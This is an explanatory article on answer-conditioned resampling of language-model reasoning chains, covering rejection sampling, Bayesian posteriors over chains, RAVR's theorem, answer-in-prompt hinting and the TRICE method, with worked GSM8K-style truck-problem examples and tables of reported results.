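# Answer-conditioned resampling of reasoning chains in language models, and whether a known answer can repair a wrong solution

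## Word problems, reasoning chains and known answers

Answer-conditioned resampling is a way to get a language model to write out reasoning for a question whose answer is already known. The model either makes repeated attempts until one ends in the known answer, or is given the answer in its prompt and writes towards it. Developers use both procedures to make training data. The procedures might also help a model that failed a problem use the right answer to find its mistake. Producing text that ends in the right number is easy to confuse with finding the mistake, but it is a much weaker achievement.

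Arithmetic word problems are the usual test because their answers are short and a program can compare them with the reference answer, the one the dataset records as correct. *Learning by Fixing* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example. A truck travels 100 kilometres in 2 hours, then continues at the same speed for another 3.5 hours. How far does it travel altogether? The reference answer is 275 kilometres.

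### How a model writes its steps

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A chain of thought, or chain for short, is the reasoning the model writes between the question and the final answer. Researchers often write x for the question, z for the chain and y for the answer.

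Language models solve more arithmetic word problems when they write out a reasoning chain. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters to write full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of their test problems. The same model trained to give the answer directly solved 5.2%. Newer models also show a gap. On the same set of problems, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports accuracies of 23.1% and 39.9% without a chain for two sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model, and between 70% and 94% with a chain for the three models it covers. Memorised answers may explain some of these results, but scores changed by less than ten points on a variant of the problems, and models still did better when they wrote out the steps.

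How the model picks each token determines whether a second attempt can differ from the first. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, so in principle it gives the same chain every time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, after a setting called the temperature, T, has adjusted the odds. If the model gives token i a raw score s_i, the probability of drawing it is

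p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

A low temperature widens the gap in probability between the most likely token and the others, and a high one narrows it; by convention, T = 0 means greedy decoding. Suppose a model working on the truck problem has written down the two travel times, and at T = 1 it gives the multiplication sign a probability of 0.6 and the plus sign 0.4. Under greedy decoding, the model wrongly multiplies on every run. When sampled at T = 1, it adds in four runs out of ten. At T = 0.5 the odds become 0.36 to 0.16, and it adds in about 31% of runs. A model can therefore fail a problem every time under greedy decoding and still often produce a good chain when sampled.

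The two settings therefore serve different purposes. Cobbe and colleagues used T = 0 when the model was given one guess per problem and T = 0.7 when it was given a hundred. In *VERS*, a study of how to shorten reasoning, Vitenko (2026) sampled at T = 0.6 and allowed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, with a further cut-off on their combined probability. If a chain needs a token that these cut-offs exclude, it has probability zero, and no amount of resampling will produce it.

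### Four chains for one truck

Here are four things a model might write about the truck.

| Chain | Steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 km/h. 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 hours. 5.5 × 50 = 275. | 275 |
| Wrong | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 km/h. 2 × 3.5 = 7 hours. 7 × 50 = 350. | 350 |
| Spurious | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 km/h. 2 × 3.5 = 7 hours. 7 × 50 = 350. Subtract 75 km for stops. 350 − 75 = 275. | 275 |
| Pasted | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 km/h. 2 × 3.5 = 7 hours. 7 × 50 = 350. The truck therefore travels 275 km. | 275 |

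In a valid chain, every step follows from the question and the steps before it. The truck problem has more than one valid chain. Hong and colleagues also give 100 + 100 ÷ 2 × 3.5, which adds the distance of the second leg to that of the first. A spurious chain reaches the right answer through at least one wrong or unsupported step. Strictly, the pasted chain is spurious too, but it has its own name because its calculation doesn't lead to its answer. The spurious chain in the table is harder to spot because the arithmetic in every line is correct and the stops sound plausible, even though they aren't in the question.

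A final-answer filter keeps a chain if its last answer matches the reference answer, without checking the steps. In this table, it discards the wrong chain and keeps the other three.

### Why the answer is often all there is

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that each token in those texts becomes more probable given the ones before it. If the texts are questions followed by good chains, the model learns to write such chains. As Cobbe and colleagues kept training on the same problems, the accuracy of the model's single best guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in a hundred guesses peaked within a few passes and then fell, because the model had become overconfident and its guesses too alike. It is therefore better to stop training early if the model will be used for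 resampling.

Developers typically have the problem x and the final answer y for a great many word problems, but a good reasoning chain z for hardly any. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone can collect problems with their final answers from online forums, whereas writing out each solution takes time. Among the older datasets that Cobbe and colleagues survey, Dolphin18K has 18,000 problems with only equations or final answers, and Ape210K has 210,000 Chinese school problems with no solutions in words. AQuA-RAT has explanations for its 100,000 problems, but its quality control was poor. Programs can generate worked steps from templates, but Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *STaR* that this requires a general solution or workable hand-written rules, in which case there may be little left for the model to discover.

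GSM8K is unusual in including worked solutions as well as answers. OpenAI released it in 2021 with a paper by Cobbe and colleagues, who paid people to write the problems and solutions. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, each needing two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Its makers thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. Researchers can withhold the solutions, give a model only the answers, and compare the result with training on the human-written solutions.

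The test was hard when it appeared. Extrapolating from their fine-tuning results, Cobbe and colleagues estimated (naively, in their own word) that an 80% score would take a model with 10^16 parameters, tens of thousands of times the size of their largest. That forecast proved too pessimistic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on the full test set of 97.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 90.3% for Haiku 4.5, the small model of the same family. Vitenko worked with a Qwen3 model of only 1.7 billion parameters that had solved 997 of the test problems in all four samples. A method that helped a model that scored in the twenties or fifties in 2021 or 2022 may not help one that fails thirty problems in the whole set.

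Some of the remaining failures are probably due to errors in the dataset. Its creators estimated that below 2% of the problems were faulty, but *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled a subset and found errors in about 5%. For answer-conditioned methods, a faulty problem does more harm than lowering the score. If the recorded answer is wrong, no valid chain leads to it, so a method that requires that answer can only return a spurious chain.

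### Procedures that look similar

A reasoning chain is answer-conditioned if someone fixed the final answer before selecting or writing the chain. An answer-blind chain comes from a model that had only the question. Several well-known procedures involve second attempts, checking or working backwards but do not condition on the reference answer.

In self-correction, the model reviews its own work with no new information. Reasoning models do this constantly, often to no effect. Vitenko examined paragraphs that open with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait", in 1,000 traces from the small Qwen3 model. The model would already have given the right answer if stopped just before 42.6% of these paragraphs, and in 97% of those cases the check left the answer unchanged. Review sometimes helps when the answer is wrong. Rinberg and colleagues took 110 GSM8K problems that Haiku had missed and a stronger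 model had solved, and had Haiku ask itself ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Haiku then solved 19.1% of the problems. When Opus answered the questions instead, Haiku solved 23.3%. Ten yes-or-no replies can encode any whole number up to 1,023, so they could in principle have given Haiku most GSM8K answers outright. Haiku asked about its method instead, and gained little from the replies of a model that could solve the problems.

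Telling a model only that its solution is wrong gives it a little of the information in the reference answer. In the truck problem, "350 is wrong" rules out one number and leaves every other number possible. But if the model retries until the grader accepts its answer, its solutions have in effect been filtered by final answer, even though the correct answer, 275, never appeared in its prompt.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples many chains without showing the model the reference answer, then returns the most common final answer. If 60 of 100 chains multiply the truck's hours and 40 add them, the vote returns 350. Selecting by the reference answer would instead keep the 40 that add. In *FOR-Prompting* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-4o scored 94% on GSM8K problems with an ordinary chain, 95% with voting and 94% when it revised its solution after a round of objections, so the three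 methods differ little at that level of skill.

A backward question hides a number in the problem, supplies a candidate answer, and has the model solve for the hidden number. In the truck problem, the hidden number is 3.5 and the candidate answer is a total. If the total is 275, then 275 ÷ 50 − 2 gives 3.5, which matches. If it is 350, the same calculation gives 5, so the total is wrong. Because the model reasons from its own guess, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, exempt such methods from their criticism of showing the reference answer, provided that the correct answer stays hidden.

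The fixed answer does not have to be correct either. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) is about generating varied reasoning behind one known student error, with tutoring examples as its data. A teacher who sees 350 for the truck might want this variety, because pupils who reach the same answer through different mistakes need different help. The pupil may have multiplied the hours, or may have taken 100 for the speed and worked out 100 × 3.5.

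### From written explanations to self-training

People wrote the first explanations for known answers. In 2019 Nazneen Rajani and colleagues gave annotators multiple-choice commonsense questions with the correct option marked, had them explain that option, and trained a language model on the explanations. Zelikman and colleagues count this among the earliest evidence that explicit reasoning before an answer helps a model reach it. The annotators had to write many thousands of explanations.

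*Learning by Fixing*, from the following year, uses no explanations. Its solver writes an arithmetic expression, and when the result is wrong, a search works back from the right answer to find one symbol to change. In the truck problem, a solver that wrongly multiplies the hours would write (2 × 3.5) × (100 ÷ 2). The total should be 275 and the right-hand bracket is 50, so the left-hand bracket should be 5.5. Replacing the 2 or the 3.5 with another number from the problem doesn't give 5.5, but changing the multiplication sign between them to a plus sign does. The solver is then trained on the corrected expression. Here the known answer does locate the error, partly because the solver can use only the numbers in the question and a few constants. It can't invent 75 kilometres of stops in a single change, as a language model writing free text can.

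Models then began writing their steps in ordinary prose. Researchers trained models on "scratchpads" of intermediate calculations, and in 2022 found that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to elicit a chain without further training. In *STaR*, published the same year, a model wrote its own chains and was fine-tuned on those that reached the correct answer. When it failed a problem, it tried again with the correct answer in the prompt. Today's reasoning models apply the same principle through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the published recipes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 reward a chain largely for its final answer.

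### Validity, faithfulness, repair and training value

All of these methods assume that a chain with the right answer is a good chain. "Good" can mean at least four things, and a chain may be good in one sense but not in the others.

Validity concerns the written steps. Puduppully and colleagues tested it on synthetic school problems whose full structure is available to a program, which can therefore check every step. They trained small models only on valid chains for problems of up to 15 operations. On the hardest test problems, which were well beyond that length, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid chains, and more than half of those chains had no syntax or arithmetic errors. The exact rate should not be applied to GSM8K, because luck plays a larger part in the synthetic problems. All their quantities lie between 0 and 22, and always answering zero scores about 15%.

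A faithful chain reports what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness depends on the model's computation, so even a perfect derivation does not establish it. If the prompt includes the answer, 275, a model could write out a valid chain for the truck problem and still have taken the number from the prompt.

Repairing a wrong solution means making it valid. Here, that requires removing the multiplied hours and everything that depended on them. The spurious and pasted chains both change the final answer from 350 to 275 without removing the mistake.

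The training value of reasoning chains is measured by fine-tuning a model on them and testing it on other problems without the answers. Validity is neither necessary nor sufficient for training value. Lee and colleagues report that chains with correct answers and plausible steps can still harm a model trained on them, because of how the generator produced them. Puduppully and colleagues found that models trained on chains with lightly shuffled words wrote no valid chains but got as many answers right as models trained on the unshuffled chains.

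## The distribution of chains given the answer

A model could write an enormous number of different chains for the truck problem, each with its own probability. Fixing the answer at 275 changes those probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the exact change:

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) p(y | x, z) / p(y | x).

The left-hand side is the posterior over chains. The model writes chain z and then answer y with probability p(z | x) p(y | x, z). Summing this product over all chains gives p(y | x), the model's total probability of answering y. The rule follows because the posterior probability of z is the share of this total that comes from z.

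The prior, p(z | x), is how often the model writes the chain when it sees only the question. The likelihood, p(y | x, z), is how often it answers y after that chain. The denominator is the same for every chain and makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, distinguish this denominator from the probability that the model gives y with no chain. The two can differ widely, as they did for Cobbe and colleagues' model.

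Sampling from the posterior is much harder than writing down its formula, as Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. A language model can readily score a finished chain followed by an answer, but it writes one token at a time, and the posterior's token probabilities depend on text it has not yet written. The truck model, for example, gives the multiplication sign a probability of 0.6 and the plus sign 0.4. Suppose 90% of its continuations from the plus sign end in 275, and 5% of those from the multiplication sign do. Given the answer, the plus sign should have probability 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05), or about 92%. But the model has no direct access to the 90% and the 5%, and finding them means running a great many continuations to the end at every token.

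### When the chain settles the answer

Most chains settle the answer by the time they finish. After "5.5 × 50 = 275", the model will almost certainly answer 275. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) argue that a good chain should leave no doubt about its answer, and they define the likelihood accordingly. They read the answer off the end of the chain, so the likelihood is 1 if the chain ends in y and 0 if it doesn't.

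The posterior is then the prior restricted to chains that end in y, with each chain's probability divided by p(y | x), which is now the rate at which the model's chains pass the final-answer filter. Sampling with only the question in the prompt and keeping the first chain that passes therefore gives an exact draw from the posterior. Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, therefore call this the statistically correct method. Its drawback is the number of attempts, which Phan and colleagues put at an average of 1/p(y | x) per success.

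Suppose that on some problem a model writes valid chains 2% of the time, spurious ones 1% and wrong ones 97%.

| Chain | Prior | Likelihood of the reference answer | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2% | 1 | 66.7% |
| Spurious | 1% | 1 | 33.3% |
| Wrong | 97% | 0 | 0% |

The filter passes 3% of chains, so finding one that passes takes about 33 samples on average. Half of all runs succeed within 23 samples, but about 5% still have no passing chain after 100. Finding a valid chain takes 50 samples on average, and the filter does not distinguish valid chains from invalid ones that also pass.

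The posterior is two-thirds valid chains and one-third spurious ones because the prior already held the two kinds in that ratio. More sampling produces more chains in the same proportion. A spurious share of one-third is realistic, since Puduppully and colleagues found a similar share on their hardest problems.

### RAVR's theorem

In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for conditioning on the answer. They offer a five-step proof that it favours good reasoning, and use this as the foundation for a reinforcement-learning method.

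1. The chain largely determines how good the whole output is, so a method that samples better chains gets better outputs.
2. The quality of a chain is s(z) = p(y | x, z), the probability that the model gives the reference answer after it.
3. The average of s over the prior, μ, is above zero. (By the counting argument above, μ equals p(y | x).)
4. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the answer multiplies each chain's probability by s(z)/μ. Chains with above-average s become more likely and the rest less likely.
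5. Therefore the average of s rises from μ to μ + Var(s)/μ.

Under the posterior, the average of s is the prior average of s(z) × s(z)/μ, which is E[s²]/μ. Since E[s²] = μ² + Var(s), this equals μ + Var(s)/μ. A variance can't be negative, so conditioning on the answer never lowers the average, and it leaves it unchanged only if every chain the model writes is equally likely to lead to the answer.

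In the 2%, 1%, 97% example, s is 1 for the valid and spurious chains and 0 for the wrong ones. So μ = 0.03 and Var(s) = 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. The theorem gives a new average of 0.03 + 0.0291/0.03 = 1. This is correct but hardly informative, because the filter keeps only chains with s = 1.

The theorem is more informative when chains don't fully determine their answers. Let s be 0.9 for the valid and spurious chains and 0.01 for the wrong ones, since a model that has worked out 350 might still answer 275 once in a hundred times. Conditioning then raises the average of s from μ = 0.0367 to about 0.66. The posterior is 49% valid, 25% spurious and 26% wrong. The wrong chains have such a large share because there are so many of them, even though each is very unlikely to lead to the right answer.

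### Does s measure good reasoning?

The mathematics in steps 4 and 5 is sound, but the premise in step 2 is doubtful. In the first version of the example, a valid chain and a spurious one both have s = 1, so conditioning multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, 1/0.03, or about 33. Lin and colleagues have proved their claim if "good reasoning" means reasoning after which the model gives the recorded answer, but if it means reasoning whose steps are valid, they need a further premise linking s to validity.

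Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness*, supply the general condition, although their own interest is in short chains. They ask when conditioning raises a score that combines s with a reward for brevity, and find that it does so exactly when the score and s don't pull against each other on average, i.e. when their covariance under the prior is not negative. The same algebra works for any score g:

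posterior average of g = prior average of g + Cov(s, g)/μ.

Let g be 1 for a valid chain and 0 for any other. In the example, Cov(s, g) = 0.02 − 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0194, and the average of g rises from 0.02 to 0.02 + 0.0194/0.03, or two-thirds. Conditioning therefore makes a valid chain far more likely, and critics of RAVR shouldn't deny that. But the whole gain comes from discarding chains with wrong answers. Among chains with the right answer, the share that are valid stays at two-thirds.

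The covariance can also be negative, for example when the dataset records a wrong answer and the valid chains have s near zero. Chen and colleagues point to another case, in which the length penalty is so large that a long correct chain scores below a short wrong one.

Lin and colleagues' first reason for choosing s is practical. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, and the probability of that answer is a natural substitute for the reward. They concede that the two don't match perfectly, but cite earlier work in which the substitute performed acceptably.

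Their second reason is an experiment with 500 questions from CrossThink-QA, a question set that covers science, economics and other subjects. They kept the 85 questions that the small model Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all eight attempts, put the answer in the prompt, and had the same model write up to eight new chains for each. GPT-5.1 labelled every chain as valid or invalid, and as independent or dependent according to whether the text showed that the model had seen the answer. They measured how much each kind of chain raised the log-probability of the reference answer above the average for chains the model wrote from the question alone.

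| Kind of chain | Questions with at least one | Mean rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, independent | 53 | 4.97 |
| Valid, dependent | 31 | 4.11 |
| Invalid, independent | 62 | 2.09 |
| Invalid, dependent | 59 | 3.27 |

On questions that had both kinds, valid independent chains raised the answer's probability significantly more than either kind of invalid chain (p = 0.006 and p = 0.039), even though most of the invalid chains also ended in the right answer. This is evidence that s carries some information about validity, but the spread is wide, and the largest single rise came from the invalid, dependent group. All four kinds of chain, including the invalid ones, raised the probability on average. Among the invalid chains, those that gave away the answer had the higher mean, which suggests that s can be wrong about validity when a chain quotes the answer, since quoting it could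 make it more probable without supporting it. These two averages cover different sets of questions, so the comparison is loose.

Even if such a tendency makes the likelihood favour valid chains two to one, the posterior can still be one-third spurious. Suppose that, before giving a final answer, the model writes valid reasoning in 2.5% of samples and spurious reasoning in another 2.5%. If it then gives the reference answer after 80% of the valid chains and 40% of the spurious ones, 2% of all samples are valid chains that pass the filter and 1% are spurious chains that pass, as in the original example.

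The value of s also depends on where the chain stops and the answer starts. The pasted chain from the truck table works out to 350 but ends with 275 as its answer. If that closing statement counts as part of the chain, s is 1, but if the chain stops at 350, s is close to zero. Chen and colleagues remove the final answer before scoring for this kind of reason. This works well against pasted answers but not against the invented stops, because "350 − 75 = 275" leads the model to 275 with or without a closing sentence.

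### Conditioning adds no new chains

A chain's posterior probability is its prior probability multiplied by s(z)/μ, so a chain with prior probability zero also has posterior probability zero. Since s(z) is at most 1, this factor is at most 1/μ. When the model reaches the answer 3% of the time, conditioning on the answer can make a chain at most about 33 times as likely as it was before.

That ceiling matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model writes a valid chain once in a million attempts but reaches the right answer through spurious chains 1% of the time. Conditioning on the answer makes a valid chain about a hundred times more likely, or one in ten thousand, so almost every sampled chain is still spurious. Under exact conditioning, a known answer helps only if the model's valid chains are common compared with the spurious ones that reach the answer, and there is no reason to expect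 that on the problems where help is most needed.

If the model can never reach the answer, μ is zero and the posterior is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Lin and colleagues assume μ > 0 in their derivation. Phan and colleagues leave a problem out of the training update until they have a correct chain for it. In practice, ordinary sampling gives almost every token some small probability, so exact zeros come mainly from sampling cut-offs. Usually μ is positive but too small for 1/μ attempts to be practical. A few failures do little to distinguish a small μ from zero, since a model with a 3% success rate fails eight times in a row 78% of the time.

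RAVR claims in its abstract to turn intractable problems into learnable ones. Exact conditioning can't do that by itself, because rare chains remain just as hard to find. The RAVR pilot instead put the answer in the prompt, and a small model then wrote acceptable chains for many of the 50 questions it had repeatedly failed.

### Why a prompt defines a different distribution

When the prompt contains both the question x and the answer y, the model samples chains z from a distribution q(z | x, y). This distribution depends on what the model has learned about text that follows a question, an answer and a request for an explanation. The posterior depends only on how likely the model is to write each chain after the question alone, and how often that chain leads to y. The two distributions need not be equal, even though both are distributions of chains given x and y.

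The truck problem shows how the posterior can differ from the distribution produced by putting the answer in the prompt. Given only the question, a model is very unlikely to subtract 75 kilometres for stops. Given the answer 275, a model that has calculated 350 can invent stops to explain the difference. If these stops have a prior probability of one in a billion, their posterior probability is at most one in thirty million (at μ = 3%), but the prompt might make them common. The prompt can also help the model find a valid solution that it would almost never have found unaided, since it could divide 275 by 50, get 5.5 hours, and identify this as 2 + 3.5. The prompt can therefore raise a chain's probability by more than a factor of 1/μ, the limit for the posterior, and the example's two-to-one ratio no longer constrains the result in either direction.

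Lin and colleagues use one symbol for both the Bayesian posterior and the prompted model's distribution, q. They derive the theorem for the posterior but obtain their answer-conditioned chains by changing the prompt, so applying the theorem to those chains requires an argument that q is close to the posterior. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the "true posterior" from a model that receives the answer as a hint. They measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/posterior) over chains drawn from q. It is zero only if the distributions agree, and infinite if q can produce a chain that has zero probability under the posterior. Their method trains the hinted model to close the gap, which would be unnecessary if prompting alone closed it. Chen and colleagues call their prompted model an engineering approximation and warn that it may write chains the question-only model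 cannot reproduce.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* that prompting a model with the answer approximates the posterior well. With the answer placed before the chain, every token of reasoning can draw on the question, the answer and the earlier steps, just as it could in a model trained to sample from the posterior. They admit some differences, such as the answer's unusual position in the text. Their argument shows that a model could compute the posterior from such a prompt, but not that any existing model does, and one of their own findings is evidence against it. They compare prompted with unprompted token probabilities to steer the model's writing, and report that the resulting signal depends very little on the answer supplied. A prompt that announced an answer without giving one worked about as well as a prompt that gave one, which lets them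 use the method on questions with unknown answers. But when chains settle their answers, the posteriors for 275 and 350 have no chain in common, so a distribution that hardly changes with the answer can't be close to both.

Masked diffusion language models can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so a user can fix the answer at the end and have the model write the reasoning before it. In *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) describe this as sampling from the posterior, though their sampling is approximate because they fill several blanks at once. They tested 1,000 GSM8K training problems that the instruction-tuned version of one such model, LLaDA, had failed. GPT-4o judged 44.1% of the filled-in chains correct, against 37.0% when the same model received the answer as a hint in its prompt. For the base version, the figures were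 33.9% and 13.5%. The position of the answer alone changed what the model wrote, especially for the base version.

Filling in can also produce chains that don't support the answer. One problem asks for the cheapest way to buy 48 pounds of flour, and the answer is five ten-pound bags for $50. With 50 fixed at the end, the model wrote that 48/10 is 4 bags, which cost $40, and that the answer is 50. An exact posterior would weight that chain by how likely the model is to answer 50 after working out $40 for itself.

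## Resampling chains until they fit the answer

Rejection sampling means drawing chains from the question alone until one ends in the reference answer. Because each success takes 1/p(y | x) attempts on average, most of the attempts go to the problems where the model is weakest. Suppose a model solves each of 90 problems nine times out of ten and each of another 10 problems once in a hundred attempts. Collecting one chain per problem takes about 100 attempts in total for the 90 easy problems and about 1,000 for the 10 hard ones.

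Developers therefore usually cap attempts at some N per problem. If p stands for p(y | x), the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With eight attempts, this chance is 99.6% for a problem the model solves half the time and 7.7% for one it solves 1% of the time.

### From sampled chains to a training signal

Researchers mostly want posterior samples in order to train the model on them. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase that quantity fastest. Phan and colleagues want to increase log p(y | x), the log-probability of the reference answer summed over all chains, and its gradient is an average over the posterior:

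∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x, y) ∇ log p(z | x).

The derivation is short if every chain determines its answer. Then p(y | x) is the sum of p(z | x) over the chains that reach y. The gradient of the log of a sum is the gradient of the sum divided by the sum, and ∇p(z | x) equals p(z | x) ∇ log p(z | x). For each chain that reaches y, ∇ log p(z | x) therefore gets the weight p(z | x)/p(y | x), which is the chain's posterior probability. *RL2ML* (2026) uses the same identity. In practice, one samples chains, keeps those with the right answer, and averages their gradients.

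Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer increases p instead of log p. Since ∇p = p ∇ log p, a problem with a 90% success rate gets 90 times the weight of a problem with a 1% success rate. Phan and colleagues attribute STaR's poor handling of hard problems to this factor, and Zhou and colleagues find the same factor in fine-tuning on correct samples. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, Zhou and colleagues find that the factor is √(p/(1 − p)). This is 3 at a 90% success rate and 0.1 at 1%, so the easier problem still gets 30 times the weight.

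*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes increasing log p instead, and describes standard reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to this. By an identity in *ANCORA* (2026), ∇ log p is the sum of (∇pass@k)/k over all k ≥ 1, where pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, k = 1.

Averaging over the successes only partly helps with hard problems, because a problem with no success in N attempts contributes nothing to the gradient. *ANCORA* notes that this multiplies a problem's expected gradient by 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For small p this factor is roughly Np, so hard problems are still neglected unless N is large.

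One remedy is to give hard problems more attempts. For an even chance of at least one success, a model needs one attempt if its success rate is 50% and 69 if it is 1%. In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed number of attempts among problems to protect those whose gradients shrink the most. With the same total number of attempts, their models solved more maze and mathematics problems at least once in several samples than models trained with the 2026 maximum-likelihood method. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) also adapts the number of attempts to the success rate, but its formula sends that number to zero as the success rate approaches zero, to avoid wasting samples on hopeless problems. Neither policy can be right for every hard problem. Extra attempts help if the model has a rare valid chain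 to find, but do harm if the recorded answer is wrong or only spurious chains reach it. These cases can't be told apart by a low success rate alone.

### TRICE: keeping the last success

Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, spreads the attempts over the whole of training and stores one chain for each problem.

1. Before training, a guide writes the first stored chain for each problem. The guide is the same model with the reference answer in its prompt.
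2. In each round, the current model sees only the questions in a small batch and writes one new chain for each.
3. A new chain that ends in the reference answer replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored chain stays.
4. A gradient step makes the stored chains more probable. It skips any problem whose stored chain still has the wrong answer.

A problem that the model has solved once therefore contributes to every later update that includes it, even when the new attempt fails.

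Step 3 looks like common sense, but it follows from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general recipe for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. The algorithm holds a current state z, draws a proposal z′ from some distribution r, and moves to z′ with probability

min{1, [p(z′, y | x)/r(z′)] / [p(z, y | x)/r(z)]}.

This rule leaves the posterior unchanged: if z is already a posterior sample, then so is the state after the move. The unknown p(y | x) would appear in both halves of the ratio, so it cancels. TRICE takes its proposals from the model's own answer-blind chains, so r(z) = p(z | x). Because p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) p(y | x, z), the prior cancels too, leaving

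min{1, p(y | x, z′) / p(y | x, z)}.

If the stored chain reaches the answer, its likelihood is 1. A proposal that also reaches the answer gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and always replaces the stored chain. A proposal that misses the answer gives a ratio of 0 and never replaces it. If both chains are wrong, the ratio is 0/0 and the stored chain stays. With graded likelihoods, a proposal with likelihood 0.4 would replace a stored chain with likelihood 0.8 half the time.

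The first accepted proposal is an exact posterior sample for the model as it stood in that round, and it keeps nothing from the guide's chain. The guide therefore matters only for problems that the model hasn't yet solved on its own, and for those the guide's chain may be one that the model would almost never write. For the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Phan and colleagues dropped the guide and started from chains written without seeing the answer. Showing the answer had made training slower and the results worse, perhaps because it encouraged untrustworthy explanations. Their method for GSM8K therefore used the known answer only to filter chains.

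TRICE still needs an average of 1/p visits to a problem between successes. In the GSM8K run, 5,000 rounds of 128 problems gave each of the 7,473 training problems about 86 attempts. A problem that stayed at a 1% success rate would have a 58% chance of at least one success, and at 0.1% the chance would be 8%. The stored chains also come from earlier versions of the model, so they can become poor samples from the current posterior when successes are rare and the model is changing quickly.

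### Learning from the wrong chains

The basic update does not use failed attempts. TRICE can also learn from them through a control variate, a quantity with a known average that is subtracted from a noisy estimate to cancel some of the noise. TRICE uses the gradient ∇ log p(z′ | x) of the new chain z′, whether that chain is right or wrong. This gradient averages zero over the model's own chains because their probabilities must add up to one, so subtracting β times the gradient leaves the average update unchanged for any fixed β.

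If the new chain reaches the answer, it replaces the stored chain, and its gradient is scaled by 1 − β. If it fails, the update raises the probability of the stored chain at full strength and lowers that of the failed chain at strength β. TRICE sets β to the success rate on the other problems in the batch. When a model solves most problems, β is close to 1, so it learns much less from a success than from a failure.

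In the truck problem with β = 0.9, suppose the stored chain is the valid one, which adds the hours, and the new chain multiplies them. Both begin by working out 50 km/h and then write a 2. Over that shared opening the two gradients nearly cancel, leaving a tenth of the stored chain's gradient. At the next token, the update raises the probability of the plus sign at full strength and lowers that of the multiplication sign at nine-tenths strength. The comparison therefore concentrates the correction on the step that went wrong, even though no one has marked it. The correction is this concentrated only when the two chains share their opening word for word. The update also affects only the model's later attempts and leaves the wrong solution unchanged.

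Wrong chains from a weak model are poor evidence, because there are so many ways to be wrong. Phan and colleagues show that the variance of an estimate built from wrong chains alone grows roughly as 1/p² when p is small. Their β is then close to zero, so the control variate has little effect until the model improves.

### What TRICE achieved on GSM8K

In 2023, Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They kept its weights fixed and trained a "soft prompt", a sequence of adjustable vectors placed before the question. The last column below is the share of training problems for which the method found a chain ending in the right answer. The researchers call these chains valid, but they checked only the final answer.

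| Training method | Greedy accuracy | Majority vote of 40 | Training problems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 53.5% | 60.1% | 80.2% |
| Human-written chains | 58.6% | 73.8% | not reported |
| TRICE without control variate | 72.8% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| TRICE | 74.7% | 82.3% | 98.8% |
| TRICE, starting from human-written examples | 77.7% | 86.6% | 98.4% |
| Rejection sampling, four attempts | 77.9% | 87.0% | not reported |

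These scores are out of date, since a small commercial model now exceeds 90%, but the order of the methods is still informative. Chains that the model wrote itself, selected only by their answers, made better training material than the solutions people wrote for GSM8K. Phan and colleagues suggest that imitating human solutions mostly teaches style, because the wording of an argument takes far more information to specify than the argument itself. They also had to stop training on the human solutions after 1,000 rounds because the model was overfitting badly. With majority voting, TRICE's lead over training on the human solutions falls from 16 points to 8.5.

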